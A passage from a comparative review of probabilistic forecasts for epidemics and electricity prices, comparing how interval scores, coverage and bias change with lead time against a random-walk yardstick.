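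Using PID for the first two horizons and the split method for the last two would give an average score of 84.6, better than the 89.1 of the split method alone, which was the best of the five methods overall. This combination was chosen using the same month of prices it was scored on, so it would need a test on another month. Although overall coverage was near 90%, coverage over rolling windows of 100 intervals fluctuated considerably.

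### Regularities and exceptions

Scores get worse with lead time in all these studies, but at very different rates. For comparison, the ideal score for a random walk grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as large at four steps as at one.

| Forecasts | Horizons compared | Growth of the score | Growth for a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, autoregressive model | 1 and 3 weeks | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
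| Ebola, mechanistic model | 1 and 3 weeks | 2.6 times | 1.7 times |
| US COVID-19 deaths, baseline | 1 and 4 weeks | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| US COVID-19 deaths, lowest WIS | 1 and 4 weeks | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| COVID-19 cases, German ensemble | 5 and 12 days | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |
| COVID-19 cases, Polish ensemble | 5 and 12 days | 3.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Electricity prices, split method | 15 and 60 minutes | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
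| Electricity prices, PID | 15 and 60 minutes | 3.3 times | 2.0 times |

The German and Polish rows use the actual lead times of the forecasts labelled one and two weeks ahead.

For simple methods that carry recent conditions forward, score growth stays close to the yardstick. Growth well above it suggests either an error that accumulates, such as a wrong trend, or short-range information that quickly goes out of date. The case forecasts and the mechanistic Ebola model fit the first explanation, and PID fits the second. Growth below the yardstick suggests information that is still useful at long lead times, such as case reports for forecasting deaths. The yardstick is rough because scores also depend on how large the numbers being forecast were in the weeks covered.

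Coverage changed less regularly with lead time. It was below nominal far more often than above, and it fell with lead time for COVID-19 cases, TinyCast and Chronos. It hardly changed for US deaths or for electricity prices, where the methods recalibrated each horizon on its own past errors. The national influenza ensemble of 2024–25 and the European death forecasts had overly wide intervals, and TimesFM's coverage fell and then rose. Widening the intervals at long horizons therefore may not correct coverage.

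Epidemic forecasts were mostly too low while numbers rose and too high while they fell, and this bias usually got worse with lead time. The autoregressive Ebola model, however, had a bias of −0.17 or −0.18 at all three horizons. Its spread grew by half between one and three weeks ahead, so the same bias meant that its forecasts were off-centre by more cases at three weeks.
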